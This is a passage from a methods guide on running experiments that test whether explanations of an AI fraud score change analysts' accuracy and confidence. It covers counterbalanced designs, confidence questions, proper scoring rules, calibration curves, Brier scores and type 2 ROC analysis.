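The law-test result shows that explanations can improve decisions, but it is weak evidence that feature attributions would. The researchers asked the language model to discuss every answer choice, so its explanations gave readers arguments they could check against the question, which feature attributions don't provide.

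The law-test experiment had no group without AI, so it cannot show whether the AI's answer helped. In the visual-puzzle experiment, the AI arms used different models, and the researchers chose the puzzles separately for each arm so that the AI would be right on exactly six of ten. Some arms may therefore have had harder puzzles. Neither experiment measured confidence, but participants did rate their understanding, the clarity of the information and their trust.

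### The same people in every arm

Putting the same people in both arms removes stable differences between them. Let σ be the standard deviation of people's results in each arm, ρ the correlation between a person's results in the two arms, and n the number of people in each arm. The standard error of the difference is:

- with different people: √(2σ² / n)
- with the same people: √(2σ²(1 − ρ) / n)

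Using the same people in both arms helps most when measuring confidence, because some people habitually answer 4 and others 3. Suppose each arm has 50 people, the standard deviation (σ) is 0.7 on a five-point scale, and the correlation between a person's scores in the two arms (ρ) is 0.8. The standard error of the difference between arms is 0.14 with separate groups and 0.06 with the same people. The correlation is lower for accuracy because luck affects the results on individual cases. The figures from Alufaisan and colleagues suggest a ρ of about 0.46, which would reduce the standard error from 1.8 to 1.4 points.

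The order then has to vary between people. Three arms have six possible orders:

| Group | Payments 1–40 | Payments 41–80 | Payments 81–120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data | Score | Explanation |
| 2 | Data | Explanation | Score |
| 3 | Score | Data | Explanation |
| 4 | Score | Explanation | Data |
| 5 | Explanation | Data | Score |
| 6 | Explanation | Score | Data |

Here "explanation" means the score plus the explanation. The experimenter randomly assigns equal numbers of people to the six groups, and everyone reviews the same 120 payments in the same sequence. Each payment then appears equally often in every arm. Each arm comes first, second and third equally often, and follows each of the other arms equally often.

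Suppose practice raises accuracy by 3 points with each block of 40 payments. If everyone saw the data first, then the score, then the explanation, the score would appear to add 3 points and the explanation another 3, even if both were useless. With the six orders, practice adds an average of 3 points to every arm, so it cancels out when the arms are compared.

With only three analysts, the experimenter can use groups 1, 4 and 5. Each arm still appears once in each position, but the score never immediately follows the explanation, so the order is not fully balanced.

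Counterbalancing does not remove carry-over that is specific to one arm. Suppose the explanation raises accuracy by 6 points over the score alone, and people who have seen explanations keep 4 of those points when they later see only the score, because they have learned which features matter. Half of the participants see the score arm second, so its average accuracy rises by 2 points and the measured benefit falls from 6 points to 4. For confidence, the bias may run the other way. People who have just lost the explanation may feel less sure than people who never had it, which would exaggerate the explanation's effect on confidence.

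To check for carry-over, the experimenter can compare people who saw the score arm before the explanation arm (groups 1, 3 and 4) with people who saw it afterwards (groups 2, 5 and 6). If the results clearly differ, the experimenter can still make a valid comparison between separate groups using the first 40 payments, though with a third of the data.

In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, the 2026 parole experiment, 48 people worked in all three arms in counterbalanced order. Confidence did not differ significantly between the arms, and accuracy was almost the same: 60.2% without AI, 59.4% with advice and 59.8% with advice and an explanation. The researchers had made the advice right in half of the cases and had used random numbers to generate the explanations, which described the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The result is therefore closer to a test of a placebo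 than of a useful explanation, and it is evidence against the idea that any extra display makes people more confident.

The arms also differed in length. Participants made 8 decisions without AI, 16 with advice and 32 with the explanation. This does not bias average accuracy or confidence, but it affects the paper's main finding, that explanations made decisions fairer. One measure of fairness was the absolute gap between each person's accuracy for male and female candidates, which tends to be larger by chance when there are fewer decisions. If people were right 60% of the time for both sexes, the expected gaps would be about 27, 19 and 14 percentage points. The observed gaps were 24, 17 and 11 points.

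The researchers had concluded from a simulation beforehand that the unequal lengths would not distort the results. These figures suggest that the unequal lengths did distort them, and that the apparent gain in fairness may come entirely from the larger number of cases, so every arm should have the same number of cases.

### Revealing information in stages

In a staged reveal, the analyst judges the phone order from the data and states a confidence level. The score of 560 then appears, and the analyst can revise both answers. The explanation appears last, and the analyst can revise both answers again. The experimenter can see which decisions changed at each step.

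*The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making* (Chae, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this layout with tabular data on loans. The 179 participants each judged four applications with the AI's prediction in view, then saw an explanation and could change their answers. Counterfactual explanations, which show what change to an application would reverse the prediction, increased the number of correct decisions by 0.31 out of four (p = 0.002). Feature attributions and if-then rules brought no significant improvement. None of the three significantly changed confidence.

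The answers people gave before seeing explanations were useful because the groups differed by chance. Among people told that the AI was 96% accurate, the counterfactual group started with 1.70 correct decisions and the rules group with 2.27. After the explanations, the figures were 1.85 and 2.23. The final answers alone would have made counterfactuals look worse than rules, although only the counterfactual group improved.

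In the staged puzzle experiment by Cohen and colleagues, the 27 students became more confident after the explanation (p = 0.010), but their accuracy did not improve (p = 0.96).

The published averages probably do not describe all the puzzles the students attempted. Each student worked through two blocks of up to eight puzzles, and a block ended once the student's first answer had differed from the AI's four times. A further analysis covers 206 puzzles on which the student and the AI disagreed. From its figures, the students' accuracy works out to 50.0% after they saw the AI's answer and 48.5% after they saw the explanation, almost the same as the published 49.8% and 48.8%. The AI was right on only 52% of these puzzles, although the students had been told that its accuracy was about 76%. The AI's answer could have a quite different effect on a normal mix of cases.

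The order of the blocks may have mattered too. Early in the task, accuracy was 43.1% among students who began with written explanations and 20.0% among those who began with heat maps. Cohen and colleagues draw no strong conclusion from this because the sample was small.

Neither staged experiment had a comparison group that looked at the case again without an explanation. An experimenter can add one by randomly choosing, for each case, whether the last step shows an explanation or only a request to review the decision. If confidence rises by 0.20 with the explanation and by 0.15 without it, the explanation accounts for only 0.05.

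### Anchoring on a first answer

People who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's results from the start, and others had to record a diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists agreed 71% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% of the time if they had answered first (p = 0.07). Those who answered first changed only 5% of the diagnoses that differed from the AI's. Overall accuracy was similar, at 91% and 90%.

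The effect was weaker in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), where pathology experts moved their estimates, on average, slightly less than halfway toward the AI's.

Studies with risk scores have also produced mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues report that *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, by Green and Chen, found that asking for a first answer slightly improved predictions. An earlier experiment on predicting re-arrest found no clear difference between the two procedures. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) reanalysed that experiment, however, and found that people relied on the AI more appropriately if they had answered first.

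Fraud analysts normally see the score as soon as they open a case. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) warns that asking people for a decision immediately before showing the AI's prediction may make them less likely to follow it. An experiment that collects a first answer before showing the score may therefore underestimate how much the score influences analysts at work. If the merchant plans to make a first answer part of the job, that order is the realistic one.

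### Demand effects and the choice of layout

If an explanation appears on a screen that previously had none, participants can guess what the study is about and may try to give the result they think the researcher wants. This is more likely to distort confidence ratings than performance, because participants can choose to report a confidence of 4 instead of 3 but can't become more accurate just by wanting to please.

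Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) used separate groups to reduce it, but accepted that putting the same people in each arm could have shown how the effect varies between individuals. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of attitudes to automated nuclear systems, defends using the same people in every arm. It cites one experiment in which telling survey participants more about the researchers' hypotheses barely changed the results, and another in which the two designs gave similar results but using the same people was more precise. These findings are reassuring, but an analyst whose employer has just bought the explanation tool may feel more pressure than an anonymous survey participant.

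With several hundred participants, separate groups are the safest choice, especially for measuring confidence. With three analysts, or even twenty, differences between people could hide a real effect, so each analyst should work in every arm in a counterbalanced order. After the main experiment, the same analysts can review another 20 or 30 payments in stages. This would show which decisions the explanation changes, without affecting the main results.

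## Asking analysts how confident they are

An analyst who thinks the order for the two phones is 30% likely to be fraudulent should decline it, because the merchant's costs make declining the better choice whenever that probability is above about 21%. If the experimenter then asks "How confident are you in your decision?", the analyst could answer 100%, meaning that declining is clearly sensible, or 30%, meaning that the buyer has a 30% chance of being a thief. If the analyst answers 100% and the experimenter compares that with how often such orders turn out to be fraudulent, the analyst will look extremely overconfident despite having made no mistake.

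### What the question refers to

| Wording | What the answer refers to | Use |
|---|---|---|
| "How likely is it that this payment is fraudulent?" | The case | Good in every arm |
| "How likely is it that the outcome will match your decision (fraud if you declined, honest if you approved)?" | This decision | Good in every arm |
| "How confident do you feel?" | Unclear: the decision, the model or oneself | Avoid |
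| "How far do you trust the risk score?" | The model | A separate question, only in arms with a score |
| "Did the explanation make you more confident?" | The analyst's theory about the explanation | Cannot replace a comparison between arms |
| "How many of these 40 payments did you judge correctly?" | Total score | Once, at the end of a block |

If an experimenter asks analysts only how confident they are, and those with a score report more confidence, the experimenter cannot tell whether they trust their own decision more or simply trust the model. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) measured confidence in oneself and confidence in the AI separately and found that advice raised both.

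An analyst's estimate of their total score cannot replace confidence ratings for individual decisions. Katyal and Fleming (2024) point out in *The future of metacognition research* that the gap between estimated and actual performance mixes how well people know when they are right with how high they tend to rate themselves. An analyst who expects to get 36 of 40 decisions right and gets 30 has overestimated by six, but only ratings of individual decisions would show whether they knew which payments were doubtful.

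Using the word "confident" in a question may itself affect performance. In *Do confidence ratings prime confidence?*, Double and Birney (2019) asked online participants to predict their scores on a set of pattern puzzles, then gave them the puzzles. In one experiment, people with high predictions solved more puzzles if the question after each puzzle contained the word "confident", even when the question was only about whether two coloured squares matched. In another, people with low predictions solved fewer puzzles if they had to say how confident they were. Asking "how likely" their answer was to be correct had no significant effect on performance.

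This is weak evidence for changing the wording, because the "confident" and "likely" groups did not differ significantly. The "likely" answers also correlated less strongly with correctness (0.44 against 0.68, on a scale from −1 to 1). For fraud reviews, "how likely" is still the better choice because the answer is a probability, which the experimenter can check against outcomes.

### Choosing a scale

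| Scale | Analyses it permits | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, fairly sure, sure | Share of "sure" answers in each arm; whether "sure" decisions are right more often | Misses small changes |
| 1 to 5 | The same, plus a finer measure of how well confidence separates correct from incorrect decisions | No calibration, because a 4 does not stand for any particular probability |
| 50% to 100% | All of the above, plus calibration and the Brier score | Assumes two options, of which the analyst always picks the likelier |
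| Probability of fraud, 0% to 100% | The same as 50% to 100%, whatever the costs of errors | The experimenter has to calculate confidence from the answer |

If analysts average 4.0 on a five-point confidence scale and 82% of their decisions are correct, the experimenter can't tell whether they are overconfident, because one analyst may use 4 to mean a 70% chance of being right and another may use it to mean 90%. Averaging the ratings also treats the step from 2 to 3 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be how analysts use the scale. A five-point scale is adequate if the experimenter only wants to know whether an explanation makes the same people more confident.

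The scale from 50% to 100% starts at 50% because someone who thought their answer was less likely than that to be right would normally switch to the other one. But an analyst may choose the less likely answer when one kind of error is worse than the other. The analyst who declines the phone order at a 30% probability of fraud has a 30% chance of being right about the buyer, and can't report that on this scale.

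For the merchant, the best question is therefore how likely the analyst thinks fraud is. If the analyst answers p, their confidence in the decision is p if they declined and 1 − p if they approved. An answer scale with steps of five percentage points is better than one with steps of ten, because with a base rate of 15% many answers will be close to zero.

The calculated confidence depends on the decision as well as the belief. If two analysts both think there is a 30% chance that the phone order is fraudulent, the one who declines it has a confidence of 30% and the one who approves it has a confidence of 70%. An arm in which analysts decline more doubtful payments could therefore have lower average confidence, even if beliefs about the payments are the same in each arm. To check for this, the experimenter can also compare how certain analysts are about the payments themselves, measured as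 the larger of p and 1 − p, which is 70% for both analysts.

### When to ask

Analysts should rate their confidence after they make the decision, on a separate screen. In *Confidence judgments interfere with perceptual decision making*, Double and Birney (2024) had students judge which of two squares contained more dots. Students were right 79.2% of the time when they only chose a side, and 79.8% when they chose a side and then rated their confidence. When they did both at once, with buttons such as "definitely left" and "maybe left", accuracy fell to 71.3% and they took longer to answer. In another experiment, accuracy did not fall when the buttons appeared 4.5 seconds after the dots, by which time the students had probably made up their minds.

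The effect may be smaller in fraud reviews, which take much longer than a brief look at dots. But buttons such as "probably fraud" and "definitely fraud" combine the decision and the analyst's confidence in the same way, and an experimenter can easily avoid them.

Asking afterwards can still affect the next case, because analysts know the question is coming. According to Double and Birney, rating one's confidence slightly lowered accuracy in some earlier studies, slightly raised it in others and made no difference in the rest. In one earlier experiment, it made decisions 23% to 24% slower. An experimenter with enough participants can measure these effects by leaving the question out for a random quarter of each arm.

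In a staged reveal, the first confidence rating helps predict who will follow the model. In Cohen and colleagues' staged puzzle experiment, each additional point of initial confidence on the five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of adopting an AI answer that contradicted the participant's own. Experimenters should collect a first rating in every arm or in none, because the rating requires a first decision, which analysts may then be reluctant to change.

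The experimenter, rather than the analyst, should also decide when the advice appears. In the first study of *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, confidence was less closely related to accuracy among people who had requested advice. Exposure to advice did not weaken this relationship in the second study, so the first result may reflect differences between people who ask for advice and those who do not.

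The confidence question has to be the same in every arm, including the wording, the scale, the starting position of any slider, and whether the case stays visible. If only analysts in the explanation arm rate their confidence, a change in accuracy could come from the rating rather than the explanation. If analysts in the score arm are asked "How likely is it that you were right?" and those in the explanation arm are asked "Given the explanation, how likely is it that you were right?", the second group may give higher ratings because of the wording.

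### Paying for honest answers

Analysts may exaggerate their confidence to look competent, or understate it to look careful. A scoring rule pays them according to the probability they report and what happens. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021) calls a rule proper if only an honest report maximises a person's expected payment.

The quadratic rule pays 1 minus the squared error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the decision was right and 0 if it was wrong. For someone with a true 70% chance of being right, the payments in dollars would be:

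| Reported confidence | Payment if right | Payment if wrong | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| **70%** | 0.91 | 0.51 | **0.79** |
| 95% | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.73 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

If q is the true probability of being right and r is the reported probability, the expected payment is 1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)². The last term is zero only when r = q, so analysts expect to earn the most by reporting honestly. Paying 1 minus the unsquared error would not reward honesty, because someone with a 70% chance of being right would expect 58 cents for reporting 70% and 70 cents for reporting 100%.

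The quadratic rule has two weaknesses. It barely penalizes small errors, since an analyst who is 70% confident but reports 60% loses one cent on average. And a cautious analyst may report 50% to get a certain 75 cents rather than report 70%, which pays 91 cents if the answer is right and 51 cents if it is wrong, even though reporting 70% would earn more on average.

The lottery version, or binarized scoring rule, deals with caution by rewarding analysts with a chance of winning a fixed prize. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) award the prize if the error is smaller than a random number. If the error is squared and the random number is between 0 and 1, a report of 70% gives a 91% chance of the prize if the decision was right and a 51% chance if it was wrong. For an analyst who is 70% sure, that is 79% overall, compared with 75% for reporting 50%. Since the only possible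 results are winning the prize or not, even a very cautious analyst should choose the report with the best overall chance.

People who see their chances of winning for each possible report often don't report truthfully. In *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) told students the probability that a computer had picked a red urn and asked them to report it back, with an $8 prize under the lottery rule. One group saw the chances of winning for every possible report. Another group learned only that an honest report gave the best chance.

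| | Saw the chances of winning | Knew only that honesty pays best |
|---|---|---|
| False reports, all probabilities | 41.5% | 21.7% |
| False reports, probabilities other than 50% | 52.8% | 20.3% |

In the group that saw the numbers, false reports tended to move towards 50%. Some students explained that a report of 50% gave them a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn it was. A third group started without the numbers but saw its chances of winning after each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% to 34.2% over ten rounds.

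A pull towards 50% could hide part of an explanation's effect. If an explanation raises analysts' real confidence from 70% to 80%, but everyone reports a figure one third closer to 50%, the reports will average 63% and 70%, and the 10-point rise will look like less than 7. Danz and colleagues found a real example when they repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. Men were more overconfident than women when participants did not see the numbers, but the gap disappeared when they did.

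Experimenters can also pay analysts for stating a probability by using a list of choices. In *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox*, the economist Paul Healy describes a list in which each row offers a choice between $10 if the event happens and $10 with a known chance, which increases from one row to the next. An analyst who believes that fraud is 30% likely should prefer the bet on fraud when the known chance is below 30%, and the known chance when it is above 30%. The computer then picks one row and carries out the analyst's choice. Participants only have to type in a number, and Healy recommends explaining the list in the opening instructions instead of showing it on the decision screen.

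Payment may not be worth the trouble online. Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon (2026), in *A Horserace of Methods for Eliciting Induced Beliefs Online*, found that the lottery rule led to larger errors than asking without payment. A method based on choices between bets also reduced accuracy, but by less. Both methods took participants more time and effort. However, the earlier research that Danz and colleagues review mostly favours payment. Banko-Ferran and colleagues tested probabilities that the researchers already knew, so their results cannot show whether payment stops a professional from exaggerating to impress an employer.

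A reasonable choice for fraud analysts is to use the lottery rule, tell them briefly that an honest estimate gives them the best chance of the prize, and provide the details on request. Only one of the 60 students who did not see the numbers asked for them. For a short online experiment, a flat fee and a clear question may work just as well.

### Keeping decision pay and confidence pay apart

If analysts earn money for both their decisions and their confidence reports, they can use the confidence payment to hedge against a wrong decision. Suppose a correct decision earns a dollar and the quadratic rule pays up to another dollar for the confidence report. An analyst who is 70% sure and reports it honestly gets $1.91 if the decision is right and $0.51 if it is wrong. Reporting 50% changes these amounts to $1.75 and $0.75, which narrows the gap by 40 cents and costs only 4 cents on average.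 A low report may therefore reflect a dislike of risk instead of doubt. The hedge might also lead the analyst to make riskier decisions.

Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2008), in *Belief Elicitation in Experiments*, propose paying for either the decision or the stated belief, chosen at random at the end, so that people can't hedge by using one payment to make up for the other. In their first tests, they found no sign that people hedged even when they could. The published version, Blanco, Engelmann and colleagues (2010), adds that many people did hedge when the opportunity was obvious and the incentive strong. Doubling both payments keeps average earnings the same, so the method adds no cost and there is little reason not to use it.

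Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, show that even with random payment, people can sometimes earn more from the confidence question by deliberately deciding badly. Suppose a doctor chooses between three diagnoses and the quadratic rule pays up to a dollar for the confidence report. If the doctor is 40% sure of the best diagnosis, an honest report earns 76 cents on average. Choosing a diagnosis that is certainly wrong and reporting 0% earns the full dollar. Fraud analysts can similarly escalate a payment and report 100% if escalated payments count as correct.

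Healy's list can also distort decisions if the bet is on whether the analyst's own decision is right. An analyst who reports honestly wins the prize with probability (1 + q²) / 2, where q is the probability that the decision is right. For the phone order, an analyst who declines has a 30% chance of being right and a 54.5% chance of the prize. Approving raises these to 70% and 74.5%. The confidence payment therefore rewards approving an order that the merchant wants declined.

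The distortion disappears if the bet is on whether the payment is fraudulent, because the analyst then has a 54.5% chance of the prize after either decision. Pęski and Stewart prove that if the answer to a question doesn't depend on a person's choice, it is always possible to reward an honest answer without affecting that choice. For the merchant, asking for the probability of fraud therefore makes it possible to pay for honest answers without distorting decisions, and also makes clear what the answers mean.

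### Escalating, abstaining, betting and hesitating

Behaviour can reveal doubt without a rating, but it also depends on things other than confidence.

Escalation depends on the stakes as well as on confidence. If an analyst is 95% sure that a payment is honest, approving it has an expected loss of 15% of its amount: $3 on a $20 payment and $72 on the $480 phone order. If escalation costs $10, the analyst should approve the small payment and escalate the large one, despite being equally confident in both. Escalation rates can also fall so low that they can't drop further when confidence rises, as in the second fraud experiment.

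Letting analysts answer "I don't know" shows only whether their confidence is below some threshold. If a correct answer earns 10 cents, a wrong one loses 10 cents and "I don't know" earns nothing, analysts should answer whenever they are more than 50% sure. If there is no penalty for wrong answers, analysts may rarely say "I don't know" simply because they lose nothing by guessing.

Bets can measure confidence more finely. Pęski and Stewart suggest asking what people would pay to have their decision replaced by the one that turns out to be best. For a $100 payment, an analyst who declines at a 30% probability of fraud expects to lose 0.7 × $80 = $56 from a false alarm, and should pay up to that much for a correction. An analyst who approves at a 5% probability should pay up to 0.05 × $300 = $15. These amounts measure the expected loss from a wrong decision, which is useful to a merchant but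 differs from the probability of being right.

Response time is the easiest of these measures to collect, since the software records it anyway. *Confidence in action*, a study of decisions and movements, found that slower responses preceded lower confidence ratings. But errors that participants noticed and reported were faster than their other errors, so a fast answer does not always mean a confident one. Response times are especially misleading for comparing arms, because an explanation that takes ten seconds to read makes analysts slower even if it makes them more confident. Within one arm, an unusually slow decision may still suggest that the analyst had doubts.

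### Always-wrong advice and "I don't know"

The largest recent experiments on abstaining gave people advice that was almost always wrong. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 online participants. Each person was asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong.

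In the first experiment, some participants could ask the model each question. It failed to respond to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used recorded wrong answers. In Studies 1b, 2 and 3, participants chose whether to see these answers, and in Study 4 they appeared automatically. Studies 2 to 4 also varied the stakes. Half of the participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for abstaining.

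| Study | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

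When people had AI advice, they almost stopped saying "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for it. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some answers that would have been correct. The scoring may exaggerate this loss. The researchers accepted "a car" as a correct answer to a question about what vehicle a character drives, so a vague guess could score a point, while copying the AI's "Fiat 500" probably would not.

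Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100 after each question. When there were no stakes, mean confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. When there were stakes, it was 37.7 without AI and 73.5 with it. People also rated their confidence after answering "I don't know", and it is unclear what such a rating means. Even if all of those ratings were zero, the mean for actual answers without AI or stakes would be only about 36, so they cannot explain the gap in confidence between people with and without AI.

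In all three studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, financial stakes raised abstention by a similar amount with and without AI, although the increase was not always significant. The researchers had predicted the increase but expected AI to weaken it. When AI was available, stakes raised the share of correct answers by 5 to 7 percentage points. Stakes also made participants request advice less often when requesting it was optional (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in Study 3). Without AI, stakes improved accuracy only in Study 2.

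These incentives were far from enough to make people abstain when they should have. In Study 3, participants with AI and stakes gave wrong answers to about 76% of the questions, which implies an average loss of 6 cents per question. Those without AI lost about half a cent per question.

The researchers suspect that asking participants how confident they were encouraged them to guess. Without AI or stakes, participants said "I don't know" to 17% of the questions in Study 2, which asked for confidence ratings, and 32% in Study 3, which did not. The two studies recruited different people, so this is not a randomised comparison, but the gap is large enough to mislead an experimenter who asks about confidence in only one arm.

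The experiments show how badly people do when they trust advice that fails, but they don't show that trusting it was unreasonable. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people's readiness to answer cannot be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the advice was wrong. But participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions the model would get wrong. Someone who expected the model to be right 70% of the time would expect to gain 4 cents by following its advice and nothing by abstaining.

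The fall in accuracy also does not show how AI affects accuracy in general, because the choice of questions made a fall almost inevitable. The researchers say they aimed to isolate the effect on behaviour and do not know whether people would abstain as rarely if the advice were usually right. Three stronger models often answered most of the same questions correctly.

Because the experiments included no correct advice, they also cannot show whether people can tell good advice from bad. A mean confidence of 75.9 is far too high when only 10% of answers are correct. But people might have been 95% confident in correct advice, which would make their lower confidence in incorrect advice useful, or they might have been equally confident in both. To find out, an experimenter has to include correct and incorrect advice in the proportions that analysts see at work, and compare confidence and abstention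 between the two.

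## Comparing confidence with accuracy

An explanation that makes analysts more confident but no more accurate may do little harm or a lot. If every confidence rating goes up a little, analysts still know which of their decisions are doubtful and can pass those cases on. If they become sure of their mistakes, they can no longer do that. Average confidence rises in both situations, so an experimenter has to compare analysts' confidence in each decision with whether it was correct.

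### Three arms with the same accuracy

In an invented example, analysts in each of three arms make 100 decisions and state how likely each one is to be right. Arm A shows the data and the score. Arms B and C each add a different explanation.

| Arm | Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| A | 80% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| A | 95% | 20 | 19 | 95% |
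| B | 60% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| B | 80% | 40 | 30 | 75% |
| B | 95% | 40 | 31 | 77.5% |
| C | 70% | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| C | 90% | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| C | 99% | 20 | 19 | 95% |

Arm C has the same results as arm A, but its analysts report confidence of 70%, 90% and 99% instead of 60%, 80% and 95%. The next table gives the measures explained in this section.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
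| Accuracy | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Mean confidence | 75% | 82% | 83.8% |
| Overconfidence (points) | 0 | 7 | 8.8 |
| Brier score of confidence (lower is better) | 0.170 | 0.202 | 0.178 |
| Area under the type 2 ROC curve (higher is better) | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Both explanations raised analysts' mean confidence but not their accuracy. Cohen and colleagues found the same pattern when they added explanations to visual puzzles, but the two averages are not enough to tell whether their participants resembled arm B or arm C.

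The difference matters if a senior colleague has time to recheck the 40 least confident decisions in each arm. In arms A and C, those 40 contain 16 of the 25 errors. In arm B, they are the 20 decisions made with 60% confidence and half of those made with 80%, and they contain about 11 errors. Rechecking 40 decisions at random would find 10 errors on average.

Arm C's inflated ratings can still cause trouble if the merchant uses a fixed threshold. If the merchant sent every decision below 65% confidence to the senior colleague, 40 would come from arm A and none from arm C.

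### Overconfidence and the calibration curve

Overconfidence is mean confidence minus the share of decisions that are correct. A negative result means underconfidence. The measure falls if analysts become less sure or make better decisions, so an experimenter should always report both mean confidence and accuracy.

Analysts can show zero overconfidence on average and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose they report 60% confidence on half of their cases and 80% on the other half, but are right 80% of the time on the first half and 60% on the second. Their mean confidence and accuracy are both 70%, but they are less accurate on the cases where they are more confident.

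A calibration curve shows such errors. The experimenter groups decisions by stated confidence and plots the share correct in each group against that confidence. With perfect calibration, as in arm A, all the points lie on the diagonal. Arm C's points lie 10, 10 and 4 percentage points below it. Arm B's curve is nearly flat, with the share correct rising only from 70% to 77.5% as stated confidence rises from 60% to 95%. Analysts in arm B are underconfident at the lowest level, which partly cancels their overconfidence at the others, so their overall overconfidence is 7 percentage points even though the average distance from the diagonal is 11.

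Points based on few decisions are imprecise. Arm B's 14 correct decisions out of 20 have a standard error of about 10 points, so the gap between 70% and 60% could easily be chance. The gap between 77.5% and 95% in the top group is too large for that. If analysts use many different percentages, the experimenter has to merge some into wider groups. The experimenter should choose these groups before seeing the results and use the same ones in every arm.

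A correlation between confidence and accuracy cannot replace the curve. Alufaisan and colleagues calculated each participant's accuracy at each confidence rating, found a within-individual correlation of 0.48, and concluded that the ratings were fairly well calibrated. But a correlation measures how closely points follow a line, whatever its slope. In arm B, the correlation between the three confidence levels and the three shares correct is 0.99, although answers rated 95% were correct at almost the same rate as answers rated 80%.

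### The Brier score of confidence

The Brier score of confidence works like the Brier score of a fraud estimate, except that the outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for a wrong one. A correct decision at 95% confidence adds 0.0025 to the total, while a wrong one adds 0.9025. Arm B has nine wrong decisions at that confidence, which account for 8.1 of its total of 20.2.

The score has three parts:

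Brier score = accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + miscalibration − separation

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the share correct in each group. Separation is the average squared gap between the share correct in each group and overall accuracy. Both averages give each decision the same weight.

| | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy × (1 − accuracy) | 0.1875 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
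| Miscalibration | 0 | 0.0153 | 0.0083 |
| Separation | 0.0180 | 0.0008 | 0.0180 |
| Brier score | 0.1695 | 0.2020 | 0.1778 |

An analyst who reported 75% confidence in every decision would score 0.1875, better than arm B. Someone who knew arm C's habits could translate its confidence ratings back into arm A's and recover arm A's score of 0.1695. Arm B's ratings contain almost no information about which decisions are wrong, so even the best translation would improve its score only to about 0.187.

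The first part of the formula makes the Brier score depend on performance. An analyst who was right 90% of the time and always reported 90% confidence would score 0.09, far better than arm A, without knowing which decisions were doubtful. A risk score or explanation that improves decisions can therefore improve the Brier score of confidence even if analysts become no better at recognizing their own mistakes.

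If the experimenter asks for the probability of fraud and calculates confidence from it, the Brier score of confidence equals the Brier score of the fraud estimates, so reporting both adds no information. For example, an analyst who estimates a 30% chance of fraud and declines an honest payment has a squared error of 0.09 on both measures.

### The area under the type 2 ROC curve

Psychologists call the decision the type 1 task and the judgment of whether it was right the type 2 task. A type 2 ROC curve plots how often people are confident when right against how often they are confident when wrong, at every threshold for counting a rating as "confident".

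| Confidence threshold | Arm A: correct decisions at or above it | Arm A: errors at or above it | Arm B: correct decisions at or above it | Arm B: errors at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 25% | 4% | 41% | 36% |
| 80% | 68% | 36% | 81% | 76% |
| 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The curve plots correct decisions against errors. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct decision has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen error, with ties counting as half. An area of 0.5 means confidence ratings distinguish correct decisions from errors no better than chance, and an area of 1 means every correct decision has a higher rating than every error.

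In arm A, 75 correct decisions and 25 errors make 1,875 pairs. The correct decision has the higher rating in 968 of them, and 659 are ties, so the area is (968 + 329.5) / 1,875 = 0.69. In arm B, the correct decision has the higher rating in 676 pairs, and 663 are ties, so the area is 0.54. Arm C has the same area as arm A because relabelling does not change the order of the ratings.

Merging ratings does change the area. If arm A's analysts could answer only "sure" or "unsure", and said "sure" whenever they would have rated their confidence at 80% or 95%, the area would be 0.66. If they said "sure" only at 95%, it would be 0.61, even though they would know just as much about their errors. This may help explain a disagreement in the literature. *Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) describes the area as insensitive to whether people prefer high or low ratings. Rahnev (2025),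 in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, recoded real ratings upwards or downwards and found that the area tended to be larger when average confidence was higher.

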